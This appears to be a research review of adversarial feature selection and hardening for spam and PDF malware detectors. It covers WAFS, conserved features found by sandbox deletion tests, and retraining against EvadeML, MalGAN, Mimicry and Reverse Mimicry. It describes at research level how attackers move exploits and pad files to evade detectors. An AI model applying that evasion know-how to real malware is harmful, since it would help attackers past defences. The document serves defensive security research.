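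The designer could include substitution in the distance measure, since WAFS works with other measures, but would first have to list the substitutes. Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues cut more than 20,000 words to 500 before running WAFS, to keep the computation manageable. They chose the words by information gain, which measures how much information a word gives about the label. Information gain ignores how easily a spammer can change a word, so this step may have discarded some of the most useful ones.

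Bao and colleagues object to comparing classifiers of different sizes by the absolute number of changes. Their objection does not affect the main comparison, because WAFS compares sets of the same size within each round, and Zhang and colleagues compared the two selection methods at equal sizes. Dividing by the largest possible change would therefore not change the ranking. The objection applies to choosing how many features to keep, and WAFS has no rule for that.

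### Filter versions and random ensembles

In *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, Wu and Li (2018) tried to avoid training a classifier repeatedly. They started from minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a filter method that adds features one at a time, favouring those that reveal a lot about the label and penalising those that repeat information from features already chosen. For 500 features, it needs 500 relevance scores and at most 124,750 scores for pairs of features, all calculated from the data without training a classifier.

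Wu and Li added robustness under attack to this score and called the result FAFS. They compared it with mRMR, ordinary wrapper selection and WAFS on spam and PDF malware, against an attacker with perfect knowledge. They report that FAFS did better under attack, took less time and had comparable accuracy. Huang, Wu and Li (2023) continued this work in *Research on filter-based adversarial feature selection against evasion attacks*.

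The redundancy penalty may be a weakness because, like an l1 penalty, it could keep "money" and drop "cash". A robustness score that counts only changes to the kept words would not correct this.

Designers could also avoid the search by relying on the l1 penalty, which selects features during a single training run. *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* recommends this against attackers who change only a few features so that their spam stays effective. That constraint is realistic, but the penalty doesn't deal with substitution either.

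In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, Zhang, Li and Ren (2024) accepted the computation WAFS requires but tried to use more of its output. Forward selection produces a feature set of every size as it runs, so they trained an SVM on each of the larger sets. Three of these SVMs, chosen at random for each decision, vote on the label. An attacker does not know which three will vote and has to aim at an average of all of them.

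They tested this ensemble on spam, PDF malware and handwritten digits, alongside an SVM with features chosen by WAFS alone. WAFS does not set the number of features to keep, so they kept half for that SVM. On PDFs, the WAFS-only SVM was clearly harder to evade than an ordinary SVM or an ensemble of SVMs trained on random halves of the features. This supports the original PDF result, though the attacks again took place in feature space. The new ensemble took almost twice as many changes to evade as the two ordinary methods, which was also better than WAFS alone. On the digits, WAFS alone gave little advantage. On spam, the new ensemble was only about as robust as the random-halves ensemble when the attacker knew everything except the random draw.

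Random voting also gives an attacker repeated chances. A spammer who sends one message to many people gets a new draw each time, so a message that passes one draw in five reaches about a fifth of the recipients. The average number of changes needed to evade the filter does not reflect this.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) also uses a random ensemble, but chooses its features without simulating any attack. It scores a feature highly if shuffling its values reduces accuracy a lot but adding a little random noise to them does not. In the paper's test, an attack that succeeded every time against an ordinary SVM succeeded 32.49% of the time against the ensemble, and 51.45% of the time against the ensemble without feature selection.

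The test used 600 artificial items with ten numerical features, none of which corresponds to a feature that an attacker cannot change. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attacker, because it tests whether a classifier tolerates small accidental errors, while a spammer deliberately chooses the words that most affect the classifier's decision. Adding a small amount of noise to a yes/no feature also has no clear equivalent in an email.

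All of these methods also assume the training data is trustworthy. *Is Feature Selection Secure Against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) and *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR* (Liu and Ditzler, 2019) study attackers who corrupt the choice of features by tampering with that data.

### Recent work on malware features

Several recent methods for choosing malware features have goals other than resisting evasion. *LLM-FS* (2026) uses a language model to select features, aiming for effective and interpretable detection. *CAFE-GB* (2026) applies gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, to separate chunks of the data, aiming for stable selection that works at scale. *Adaptive Malware Detection using Sequential Feature Selection* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a system to decide which feature of a file to examine next and when to stop.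 Its evaluation covers detection performance, the contribution of each component, the system's decision patterns and a comparison of two learning architectures, but does not test evasion.

Meymani and Razavi-Far do consider attackers in their study of malware data, and their results give reason for caution with ordinary wrapper methods. Recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly trains a classifier and drops the feature that contributes least, often made classifiers less robust when the attack shifted every feature by the same amount. Ranking features by how much accuracy falls when their values are shuffled gave the most consistent improvements. They mention WAFS as related work but do not test it, and they leave evasion attacks to future research.

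*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) is an exception, because it uses examples of attacks to select features automatically.

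## Finding conserved features of malicious PDF files with a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers only add objects to a PDF. To test what attackers can change, Tong and colleagues removed objects from real malicious PDFs one at a time, opened each altered file in a sandbox, and noted which removals stopped the malware from working. The features that record the objects the malware needed should be the hardest for an attacker to change.

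Tong and colleagues call such features conserved, a term from virus research. Vaccine designers look for conserved regions of a viral protein, which stay the same while the rest of the virus changes. In an early draft of the paper, *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017), they noted that researchers had generally doubted whether anyone could find such features or use them for defence.

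### One change at a time

By their definition, a feature is conserved if changing it, with no other deliberate change to compensate, breaks the malicious function. In the small PDF that runs an exploit when it opens, /OpenAction/JS is conserved because deleting it removes the exploit. A /Metadata entry in the same file would not be conserved, because the exploit runs without it.

A simulated attack can produce harmless files if it ignores which features the malware needs to work. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports a search for the fewest feature changes that would get malicious PDFs past four detectors made of decision trees. The search succeeded for all 3,416 malicious test files and never needed more than 15 changes. Against the smallest detector, two deletions were enough for 10% of the files. In the paper's example, one of the deleted paths was /Names/JavaScript/Names,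 which leads to a script. None of the PDFs built from the altered feature lists was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the exploit.

Attackers can still change a conserved feature if they change something else as well. A viewer runs a script under /OpenAction/JS or /Names/JavaScript when it opens the file, so an attacker can move the exploit from one place to the other, much as a spammer replaces "money" with "cash". The same researchers built an attack that moves exploits between such trigger points and tested it on a 100-tree detector whose malice score never falls when a feature value rises. Every malicious file evaded the detector with at most ten feature changes.

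Testing one change at a time can also miss features that matter. If a file carries its exploit in two places, the malware still works after either copy is removed, so neither feature would count as conserved, even though the attacker has to keep at least one. A designer could merge the two into a single feature, as Li and Vorobeychik did with synonyms, but would first have to know that the two places are interchangeable.

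### Deleting and replacing objects

Tong and colleagues started from 40 malicious PDFs, which they call seeds. These came from a set of 500 that earlier researchers had chosen because Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox, reliably recognises their behaviour. Cuckoo opens a file in a virtual machine and looks for signatures, which are patterns of suspicious activity such as unusual system calls or network traffic.

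The procedure reads each seed's objects with a modified version of pdfrw, a Python library for PDFs. It deletes one object, writes the remaining objects to a new PDF and opens that PDF in Cuckoo. If several objects share a structural path, it deletes them together, so that that path's feature changes from 1 to 0. If Cuckoo reports any signature, the malware still works without the object, and the feature is not conserved. If Cuckoo reports nothing, the feature becomes a candidate.

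The procedure then replaces each candidate object with an object from a benign PDF and runs the file again. If the sandbox still detects a signature, the procedure removes that feature from the candidates. The remaining features form the seed's conserved set. This second run accounts for attackers who swap objects instead of deleting them. It also rules out objects that the file needs in some form but whose content is unrelated to the attack.

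The table below shows how this could go for the small PDF with a /Metadata entry added. The sandbox results are invented.

| Structural path | After deletion | After replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| /OpenAction/JS | No signature | No signature | Conserved |
| /Pages/Count | No signature | Signature | Not conserved |
| /Metadata | Signature | Not needed | Not conserved |

In this example, the viewer rejects a file with no page count but accepts one in which an object from another document replaces the page count.

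The procedure also records which features depend on others. Deleting /OpenAction removes everything below it in the tree, so /OpenAction/JS and /OpenAction/S also change from 1 to 0. Tong and colleagues call these two features dependents of /OpenAction.

A file with 100 structural paths, ten of which become candidates, takes only 110 sandbox runs. By comparison, EvadeML could create up to 960 variants of a single file with the settings that Tong and colleagues used. EvadeML is an attack program that mutates real PDFs until one gets past the detector and still triggers the sandbox.

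### Merging the results from different files

Each seed produces its own set of conserved features, and these sets conflict because a path that leads to the exploit in one file may play no part in the attack in another. A detector needs one list for all files, so Tong and colleagues merge the sets with a procedure they call forward elimination.

It begins with every feature that is conserved in at least one seed. For each of these, it counts the seeds in which the feature is conserved and the seeds in which it is present but not conserved. It drops the feature if:

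non-conserved count ≥ β × conserved count

The parameter β sets how strongly the procedure leans towards keeping features. Tong and colleagues set it to 3.

| Seeds where conserved | Seeds where not conserved | 3 × conserved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | Dropped |
| 11 | 29 | 33 | Kept |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | Kept |

A feature that is conserved in 10 files is dropped if it is non-conserved in 30. Seed files that lack the feature aren't counted, so two files can be enough to keep a rare feature on the list.

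When the procedure drops a feature, it also drops that feature's dependents. For example, if malware works without /OpenAction, it also works without everything below /OpenAction. This makes sense within one file, but the procedure pools dependents from all the seed files, so it can drop a dependent that is essential in a few of them.

With β at 3, a feature needs to be conserved in only slightly more than a quarter of the seeds that contain it. The merged list therefore includes features that some malicious files, possibly most of them, can lose without harming the attack. Tong and colleagues accept this because they prefer to protect a feature even if only some malware needs it.

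### Applying the list to other detectors

The deletion tests use the structural paths of SL2013, Šrndić and Laskov's detector. Tong and colleagues could also get conserved features for two other detectors without running any malware again.

Hidost, a later version of SL2013, merges similar structural paths, which reduces the number of features from 6,087 to 961. Tong and colleagues found Hidost's conserved features by applying its merging rules to SL2013's conserved paths.

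The other detector was a version of PDFrate with 135 features, each recorded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. These features don't correspond directly to structural paths, so for each seed, Tong and colleagues made a copy of the PDF for each path in its conserved set, with that path deleted. They counted a feature as conserved for that seed if it was 1 in the original and 0 in any copy, then merged the results by forward elimination as before.

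Tong and colleagues suggest that this method works for any PDF detector with yes/no features. It does not extend to features that are counts, which they left to future work. If a file contains five scripts, for example, deleting one lowers the count to four, but it is unclear whether the attacker needs five scripts, four or just one.

### What the procedure found

The procedure found eight conserved features for SL2013, out of 6,087. Seven of them are also the conserved features of Hidost.

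| Conserved path | Refers to JavaScript | In Hidost's list |
|---|---|---|
| /Names | No | Yes |
| /Names/JavaScript | Yes | Yes |
| /Names/JavaScript/Names | Yes | Yes |
| /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS | Yes | Yes |
| /OpenAction | No | Yes |
| /OpenAction/JS | Yes | Yes |
| /OpenAction/S | No | No |
| /Pages | No | Yes |

For PDFrate, the procedure found four out of 135: count_javascript, count_js, count_page and count_box_other.

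Several of these features are of little use for telling malicious files from harmless ones. Deleting /Pages breaks a malicious document, so its malware cannot run, but deleting it breaks a harmless document too. Nearly every PDF therefore has a value of 1 for /Pages, which makes the feature useless for separating the two classes even though attackers cannot remove it. /OpenAction and /Names are somewhat more informative, but ordinary documents also use /OpenAction to choose the page that opens first and /Names to label places that links can point to. /OpenAction/S records only that the action has a stated type, which need not be JavaScript.

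The PDFrate feature count_box_other looks like a side effect of the method. It counts page boxes, which set the dimensions of a page, whose size matches no standard paper size. Deleting the pages of a seed removes its page boxes, so the feature changes to 0 and counts as conserved. An attacker could probably get the same change by resizing the pages to A4, with no effect on the exploit. The procedure did not test that edit, because it only checks which features change when a necessary object is deleted, not whether an attacker could change them in some other way.

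### Could ordinary feature selection have found them?

Statistical selection, which relies on how features vary between malicious and benign files, can be misleading about which features malware needs. In SL2013's training data, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS and /Names/JavaScript/Names/S always appear together, so any method that looks only at the data must treat them as equally useful. The first is conserved, but EvadeML deleted the second in some attacks and the malware kept working. Tong and colleagues point out that some features are typical of malware only because malware authors are lazy. For example, a malicious PDF often has little ordinary content, but its author could easily add more.

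To test this, they trained linear SVMs with an l1 penalty. They adjusted the penalty until each model kept as many features as there were conserved ones, then reduced it until the model included every conserved feature.

| Detector | Conserved features | Recovered by an l1 model of equal size | Features needed to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 8 of 6,087 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 7 of 961 | 3 | 154 |
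| PDFrate (yes/no) | 4 of 135 | 1 | 83 |

The PDFrate model had to keep 61% of all its features before it included the four conserved ones.

These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. Many of the conserved features overlap, since a file with /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS also has the three paths above it. The l1 penalty tends to keep only one of several overlapping features, so some of the missing ones may have been redundant. A feature like /Pages also carries almost no information that a statistical method could use.

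In a more direct test, reported in the early draft, Tong and colleagues attacked the selected features with EvadeML. The l1 model with eight features had an evasion robustness of 20%, barely better than the 16% of the full SL2013 detector. Its AUC on unaltered files was above 99%. Eight features are therefore enough for high accuracy, but the eight selected statistically are easy for an attacker to change.

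### A detector with only conserved features

Tong and colleagues also trained a classifier on the eight conserved features alone. EvadeML failed to evade it with any test file, an evasion robustness of 100%. They describe this as true almost by construction. The procedure had kept features whose removal stops the sandbox from detecting malicious behavior, and EvadeML discards any variant in which the sandbox detects none. The result shows that the list holds for files beyond the 40 seeds, but it provides little evidence about attacks that make other kinds of edits. Another attack defeated the conserved features of the PDFrate version by exploiting a bug in how PDFrate extracts them.

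In the early draft, the classifier was much less accurate than the full SL2013 detector, with an AUC of just under 95% against more than 99.9%. It did relatively poorly at low false positive rates, which matter most in practice.

This is unsurprising because the classifier uses only eight yes/no features. They allow at most 256 combinations, and the real number is far smaller because a path such as /OpenAction/JS exists only in files with /OpenAction. A tax form that uses a script to check its entries can have the same combination as a PDF that uses a script to attack the viewer, so the classifier cannot tell them apart.

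Half of the conserved features refer directly to JavaScript, so for detection alone they mostly show that these attacks need scripts. They are more useful as a limit on simulated attacks. The l1 model and the full SL2013 detector are accurate because of features that attackers can change. A designer can keep that accuracy without fully trusting those features by training with simulated attacks that leave the conserved features unchanged. /Pages is useful for this purpose even though it is the same in every file, because it is one of the features that simulated attacks must not delete.

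### How automatic the procedure is

The sandbox procedure, not a person, determines which features are conserved, and it would give the same list to someone who knew nothing about PDFs. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the conserved features as the product of expert experience, which does not match this procedure. However, people still have to supply several parts of the procedure.

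The hardest requirement to meet is a sandbox that recognises the attack. The seeds came from a set of 500 files, which earlier researchers had selected from 10,980 malicious PDFs by keeping only those that Cuckoo detected reliably. The procedure therefore cannot use about 95% of that collection. A file may show no signature in the sandbox because its exploit needs a particular version of the viewer or a server that has since gone offline. The procedure cannot then test which deletions make the signature disappear.

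The signatures also introduce errors. The procedure treats any signature as proof that the malware still works, even if the altered file has lost part of its function. A deletion that merely delays an attack until after sandbox monitoring ends would make a harmless object look essential. People have to write the signatures, so the list can cover only kinds of attack they already know how to recognise.

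The parser is another weak point. Attackers often write malformed PDFs that a viewer opens but other software cannot read. Liu and colleagues ran popular parsers on roughly 65,000 PDFs and counted the files each failed to finish parsing. The 2018 release of pdfrw failed on 4,640, about 7%, while the C library MuPDF failed on 238. Liu and colleagues attribute the Python parsers' failures to their reliance on the cross-reference table, which can be wrong in a malicious file. They wrote a parser that scans for objects directly and repairs common errors, and it failed on none. Tong and colleagues used a modified pdfrw, which may have done better than the standard release. Still, their procedure cannot test which parts of a file matter if it cannot parse the file, and replacing the parser would be an easy improvement.

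How far the results apply depends mostly on the seeds. Apart from /Pages, every path on the SL2013 list either leads to a script or labels one. Exploits can also target the way a viewer handles fonts, images or forms, and a PDF can do harm with only a link to a fake login page. None of these attacks needs the scripts on the list. A designer could rerun the procedure with seeds of each kind, but each feature would then be essential to only one group of files. During forward elimination, any feature that also appears in the other groups without being essential could fall below the threshold of one quarter. Keeping a separate list for each kind of attack would avoid this, though someone would have to sort the seeds first.

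### Later searches for features that malware needs

Much of the later work chooses durable features in other ways. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* includes a set of Windows features that the researchers picked by hand because attackers would struggle to change them without the malware's source code. To detect malicious web domains, *Less is More* (2020) combined a feature selection procedure with new features meant to withstand tampering. The resulting models were more precise on manipulated data and still worked well on clean data.

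*TIF* (2025), a method for Android malware, automates the search but uses dates instead of a sandbox. Ordinary training often favours features that predict the label well for a while and then stop working. TIF divides the training apps by period and penalises the detector for relying on features whose connection with the label changes between periods. This finds features that malware authors have not changed so far. Some of these may be conserved, but others may have lasted only because nobody had a reason to change them. For example, before EvadeML, /Names/JavaScript/Names/S would have looked just as stable as its conserved neighbour.

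The recent work closest to Tong and colleagues' idea is *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), which runs the malware but does not take it apart. *Trident* gave a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the sandbox reports of 4,307 malicious Windows programs. For each program, the model identified the behaviours that distinguished it from harmless software and wrote a detection rule for each behaviour. A rule might detect a certain way of hiding files or of restarting after a reboot.

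The model's judgement was not reliable enough to use unchecked. For instance, it labelled changes to a computer's internet proxy settings suspicious, but a rule for that behaviour matched 158 of 7,006 benign programs. Saul and colleagues therefore discarded every rule that matched any of those benign programs, along with rules that failed to run properly. This left 8,648 of the 13,998 rules, and grouping near-duplicates reduced them to 2,396.

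These rules still worked on newer programs. Saul and colleagues wrote them from programs that had appeared by September 2019 and tested them on programs from the following 12 months. When a match with any rule counted as malicious, the rules caught 94.2% of malware and flagged 1.6% of benign programs. Saul and colleagues also compared a decision-tree detector trained on EMBER features with a version of the rules in which the language model settled uncertain cases. On malware families absent from the training data, the version with rules missed a smaller share in 11 of the 12 months. On families in the training data, the decision trees missed under 5% in most of the early months but about 15% in the last two, while the version with rules missed between 3% and 7% throughout. Saul and colleagues repeated the exercise with malware from 2026, which Gemini could not have seen in training, and the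 new rules caught 93.9% of it.

Saul and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily pad a program with dummy code but would struggle to invent a new way of surviving a reboot. The results fit this argument but don't prove it. The malware in the test did change, but not because its writers were trying to evade these rules. The filtering step checks that a behaviour occurs in malware and not in a sample of benign programs. This is a statistical test, like those that picked the wrong features for SL2013. Nobody removed a behaviour from a program to see whether the attack still worked.

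Trident also depends more heavily on a sandbox than Tong and colleagues' procedure, which needs one only to build the list of conserved features. Their finished detector reads each PDF without opening it in a PDF viewer. Trident has to run every program it checks in the sandbox, which can take five minutes or more. Most of the malware its rules missed had left almost nothing in the sandbox report, often because it crashed or detected the sandbox and did nothing.

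Malware that hides in this way would also be useless as a seed for the deletion test. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes a possible remedy. A language model helps write rules that bypass the malware's sandbox checks, the sandbox runs the program again, and the process repeats with feedback from each run. The method exposed behaviours and signatures of known malware families that did not appear in an ordinary sandbox run.

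Even with a better sandbox, the deletion test would be harder to apply to Windows programs than to PDFs. A PDF is a tree of separate objects, and a viewer can often still open the file after one of them is deleted. A compiled program is more likely to crash when a part is deleted, even if that part had nothing to do with the attack, so the test would label many ordinary parts as essential.

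## Training PDF detectors against attacks that leave conserved features fixed

Eight conserved features are too few for an accurate detector, but they can make a simulated attack more realistic. Tong and colleagues trained PDF detectors against simulated attackers who could change any feature except the conserved ones, then attacked the detectors with edited PDFs. They also trained detectors against simulated attackers who could change every feature, to test whether training on altered feature lists prepares a detector for altered files.

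### EvadeML, a search over real files

Tong and colleagues' main test was EvadeML, a genetic search that Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) introduced in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*. EvadeML starts with a working malicious PDF and makes altered copies by deleting objects at random, inserting objects from harmless PDFs, or swapping one object for another. It gets a score for each copy from the detector and checks in a sandbox whether the copy still behaves maliciously. It then alters the most promising copies to make the next generation. The search ends when a working copy gets a benign label or the generations run out. Tong and colleagues allowed 20 generations of 48 copies.

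EvadeML, an attack by Xu and colleagues, needs the detector's scores but not its features or weights. Most other attacks on real PDFs only add objects, to avoid breaking the malware. Xu and colleagues found working evasions for all 500 of their malicious files, both against PDFrate and against SL2013, Šrndić and Laskov's detector. When Tong and colleagues repeated the attack on SL2013, the detector still caught 16 of 100 files. They traced the difference to a bug that had made EvadeML compute the wrong feature values.

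### Turning an attack into training data

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors with the same kind of retraining loop that Li, Vorobeychik and Chen had used on spam filters. The loop works with any attack, but it is slow with EvadeML because a sandbox has to run every altered copy. Tong and colleagues therefore attacked the detector with only 40 malicious PDFs in each round and kept 100 others for testing. The rest of the training data was about 10,000 PDFs from Contagio, a public malware archive. On SL2013, the first few rounds achieved little because EvadeML kept finding new ways past the detector. EvadeML began to fail clearly only after the sixth round, and the loop stopped after the tenth, when EvadeML could no longer get any of the 40 files past the detector.

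The simulated attack edits feature values directly, so it needs no sandbox. Starting from a malicious list xᴹ, it looks for the list x that solves:

minimise g(x) + λ c(x, xᴹ)

Here g is the detector's score, c is the squared distance between the lists, which for yes/no features is the number of features changed, and λ is the penalty for each change. The search picks a feature at random, changes it if that lowers the total, and continues until no single change helps. It then repeats from several random starting points. The version with conserved features also requires xᵢ to equal xᴹᵢ for every conserved feature i.

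The small PDF from the first section shows how this condition works. The detector in that example labels a file malicious if its weighted total exceeds 1, and λ is 0.005, the value Tong and colleagues used most often.

| Structural path | Weight | Original file | Attack with no limits | Attack with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /OpenAction/JS | +2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/S | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
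| /AcroForm/XFA | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| /Pages/Count | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| /Metadata | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| /PageLayout | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

Both attacks get past the detector. The unlimited attack deletes the script, so its feature list describes an ordinary document with pages, metadata and a layout setting. Adding that list to the training data as malware teaches the detector to flag harmless files. The other attack keeps the script, so its feature list still describes a PDF that runs a script when it opens. Training on that list teaches the detector that metadata and a page layout do not make such a file safe.

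### Results against EvadeML

Tong and colleagues ran a new EvadeML attack on each detector after training was complete. The table shows each detector's evasion robustness on the 100 test files as a percentage.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on unlimited feature-space attacks | Retrained with conserved features fixed | Retrained with only JavaScript features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
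| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 | 100 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 | 53 |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2 | 96 | 100 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| PDFrate, yes/no features | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For the two detectors that use structural paths, training against unlimited feature-space attacks was a poor substitute for training against real ones. EvadeML still got 38 of the 100 test files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost. Fixing the conserved features during training cut those numbers to 13 and zero. With only 100 files, small differences mean little. SL2013 caught 87% of the files, but sampling error alone could put its true rate anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

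Training against a more restricted attacker probably produced a stronger detector because many of the unlimited attacker's successes are useless to a real one. Chen, Wang, She and Jana measured this in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, using neural networks that read Hidost's features. When they altered feature lists freely, the networks caught under 1% of them on average. They then built PDFs from 495 of the altered lists and opened them in a sandbox. Only about 6% of the attempts produced a file that still behaved maliciously and got a benign label. A detector trained on such lists therefore learns mostly from malware that doesn't work.

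The JavaScript column is harder to explain. It shows what happens if an expert skips the deletion tests and holds fixed only the obvious candidates, the features that mention JavaScript, which are the same four paths for both detectors. This beat the full list on SL2013 but did worse than holding nothing fixed on Hidost. Tong and colleagues leave open how much small changes to the list matter, and these results suggest that they can matter a lot.

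A detector can also get a perfect score against EvadeML and still be useless in practice. Tong and colleagues built one with a single feature, whether the PDF contains any JavaScript, and EvadeML never evaded it. But it flagged 4% of benign files and missed the 14% of malicious files that attack without JavaScript. At the same false positive rate, the detector built on SL2013's eight conserved features missed 11% of malicious files.

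The most surprising result was that replacing each of PDFrate's numerical features with a yes/no feature raised its evasion robustness from 2% to 100% without any retraining, while AUC stayed above 99.9%. A plausible reason is that yes/no features make padding pointless. Inserting a hundred more pages greatly changes a page count, but not whether the file has pages.

Hidost's designers merged similar structural paths into a smaller feature set, partly to make evasion harder, but Hidost let through 98 files and SL2013 let through 84. Having fewer features may have made evasion easier, as with some of the spam filters.

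### The cost in false alarms

All the retrained detectors kept an AUC near or above 99%, but some caught less malware at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. Retraining on EvadeML barely reduced detection at those rates, and Hidost even caught slightly more malware when false alarms were close to zero. After retraining on unlimited feature-space attacks, Hidost caught far less malware at false positive rates below 1%. The same training made PDFrate with numerical features fully resistant to EvadeML, but its detection rate fell most at false positive rates below 1.5%.

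Fixing the conserved features recovered much of this accuracy. SL2013 lost a little accuracy, and only at the very lowest false positive rates. The yes/no version of PDFrate did much better than after unlimited attacks. Hidost's AUC was about 99.8%, still lower than after retraining on EvadeML.

Liu and colleagues later tested the Hidost model that Tong and colleagues had trained with conserved features fixed and then released. Its AUC on Contagio files was 99.84%, but at its standard threshold it flagged 4.96% of the benign ones. It also flagged 12.59% of 24,000 newer benign PDFs, which included bills, books and interactive forms. At these rates, an office that receives 10,000 harmless attachments a week would get about 500 to 1,300 false alarms.

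A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more malware. Liu and colleagues blame the false alarms on the training, which they think puts too much weight on catching altered malware, and on changes in benign PDFs over time. They did not run the original Hidost on the newer files, so they cannot separate the effects of the two causes.

### Five other attacks

A detector trained on EvadeML has practised against the attack that then tests it. Tong and colleagues therefore ran five more attacks.

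| Attack | General idea | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Make a malicious PDF resemble a chosen harmless one, with 30 harmless files to choose from | The features |
| Mimicry+ | The same, but copy the 30 files that the detector rates most benign, and discard results that no longer work | The features and the detector's scores |
| MalGAN | Train a neural network to choose which features to add to a malicious file | The features and the detector's verdicts |
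| Reverse Mimicry | Start from a harmless PDF and place a malicious script inside it | Nothing about the detector |
| Custom attack | Exploit a flaw in the program that extracts PDFrate's features, so that it overlooks signs of a script | The flaw, but nothing about the trained classifier |

Mimicry comes from Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), a case study of attacks on the online PDFrate service. Mimicry, Mimicry+ and the custom attack work only against PDFrate.

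Detectors hardened on EvadeML often failed against other attacks. MalGAN reduced the robustness of most of them to 0%. Most Mimicry+ files evaded the version of PDFrate that uses numerical features, and the custom attack cut that detector's robustness from 96% to 30%. Reverse Mimicry, which used 376 working files, also defeated most of the hardened detectors.

The detectors trained with conserved features fixed did far better. All three stopped every MalGAN attack, and PDFrate also resisted Mimicry and Mimicry+. The yes/no version of PDFrate remained 98% robust to the custom attack. A classifier built only on PDFrate's four conserved features fell to 0%, because the attack was designed to hide those features.

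Reverse Mimicry was the exception. A substantial share of its files evaded the classifiers that used only conserved features, and it sometimes evaded the retrained detectors too. On Hidost, retraining with conserved features fixed did nearly 20 percentage points better than using those features alone. The attack places the script at a structural path that the detector does not record. SL2013 keeps only common paths, so an attacker can use a rare one, which is another case of feature cross-substitution. Retraining on the recorded paths cannot reveal a script placed elsewhere. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on structure may be inherently difficult to harden for this reason.

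Of the five attacks, MalGAN provides the weakest evidence, because nobody turned its altered feature lists into PDFs or checked that they still worked. Tong and colleagues count it as a realizable attack because it only adds features, and an attacker can easily add objects to a PDF. That argument is reasonable for structural paths but weaker for PDFrate, whose features are less directly tied to single objects.

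### Why did the defence survive an attack on its own features?

The custom attack violated the training assumption by changing features that the simulated attacker was not allowed to change. The defence still worked, and the results allow a partial test of why.

One explanation is that the retrained detector uses more evidence. Fixing the conserved features limits the simulated attacker, but the detector still uses all 135 of PDFrate's features. Hiding the signs of a script removes only some of that evidence, whereas a classifier with only four features has none left. This must be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because PDFrate with numerical features also had all 135 after retraining on EvadeML and still fell to 30%.

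The choice of training attack explains more. The same numerical version of PDFrate scored 100% against the custom attack when Tong and colleagues had retrained it on unlimited feature-space attacks. The features and type of classifier hadn't changed, so the difference came from the retraining. EvadeML uses material from a few harmless PDFs to produce edits that happen to get its 40 files past the detector. The feature-space search can combine changes to any features, so the detector trains on a wider range of altered feature lists. It probably also trains on more of them, because Tong and colleagues say they limited EvadeML to 40 files to save time.

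This also explains the MalGAN result. MalGAN only adds features, and the simulated attacker could add any feature that was not conserved, so the detectors had already trained against attacks of that kind.

Unlimited retraining made the yes/no version of PDFrate 100% robust to the custom attack, slightly better than the 98% with conserved features fixed, so the conserved features did not produce that resistance. Fixing them reduced false alarms for PDFrate, and for SL2013 and Hidost it also improved robustness.

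It is less clear how the defence would do against an attacker who hides the conserved features and then adjusts the other features to evade the detector. The custom attack made the same edits regardless of the detector's response, and the constrained training never included lists with the conserved features missing, so the 98% result shows resistance to only one fixed attack. Tong and colleagues suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

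The experiments also cover only one file type and one kind of classifier, an SVM with a curved boundary. The 100 test files for EvadeML, like the 40 training files, came from the 500 that Cuckoo detects reliably, so the test gives little evidence about other malware. The constraint applies only to yes/no features, so the table has no entry for it in the numerical PDFrate row.

### A graded limit for numerical features

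Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, offer a softer version of the constraint that works with numbers. Training against simulated attacks usually allows any change δ whose overall size stays within a budget:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This treats every feature as equally easy to change. Erdemir and colleagues replace it with:

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

The matrix Ω limits how much the simulated attacker can change the features. In the simplest case, it has one number per feature, and a higher number allows less change to that feature. In the extreme case, the attacker cannot change a feature at all, and Erdemir and colleagues compare such features to Tong and colleagues' conserved features.

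Their most successful automatic method uses benign files to set the penalties for the simulated attacker's changes. It measures how much each feature varies among these files and how features vary together, and gives smaller penalties to changes that follow the same pattern. Suppose the number of pages in benign PDFs has a standard deviation of 10, the number of scripts has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. Changing the page count by 10 then carries the same penalty as changing the script count by 1. If benign PDFs with more pages also tend to have more fonts, raising both together carries a smaller penalty than it would if they were unrelated. The penalties are meant to steer the simulated attacker towards feature lists that look like those of real benign files.

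They tested neural networks with PDFrate's 135 features on files altered by EvadeML.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered files | Altered files caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Simulated attacks, equal prices | 97.64% | 87.4% |
| Simulated attacks, prices from benign files | 97.83% | 92.9% |

Using the data to estimate how hard each feature is to change helped, but most of the gain came from training on simulated attacks, with or without those estimates. Both kinds of retraining also lowered accuracy by nearly two percentage points. The altered files came from an existing repository, so EvadeML could not search for weaknesses in the retrained networks. Tong and colleagues' test was harder because its search responded to each new detector.

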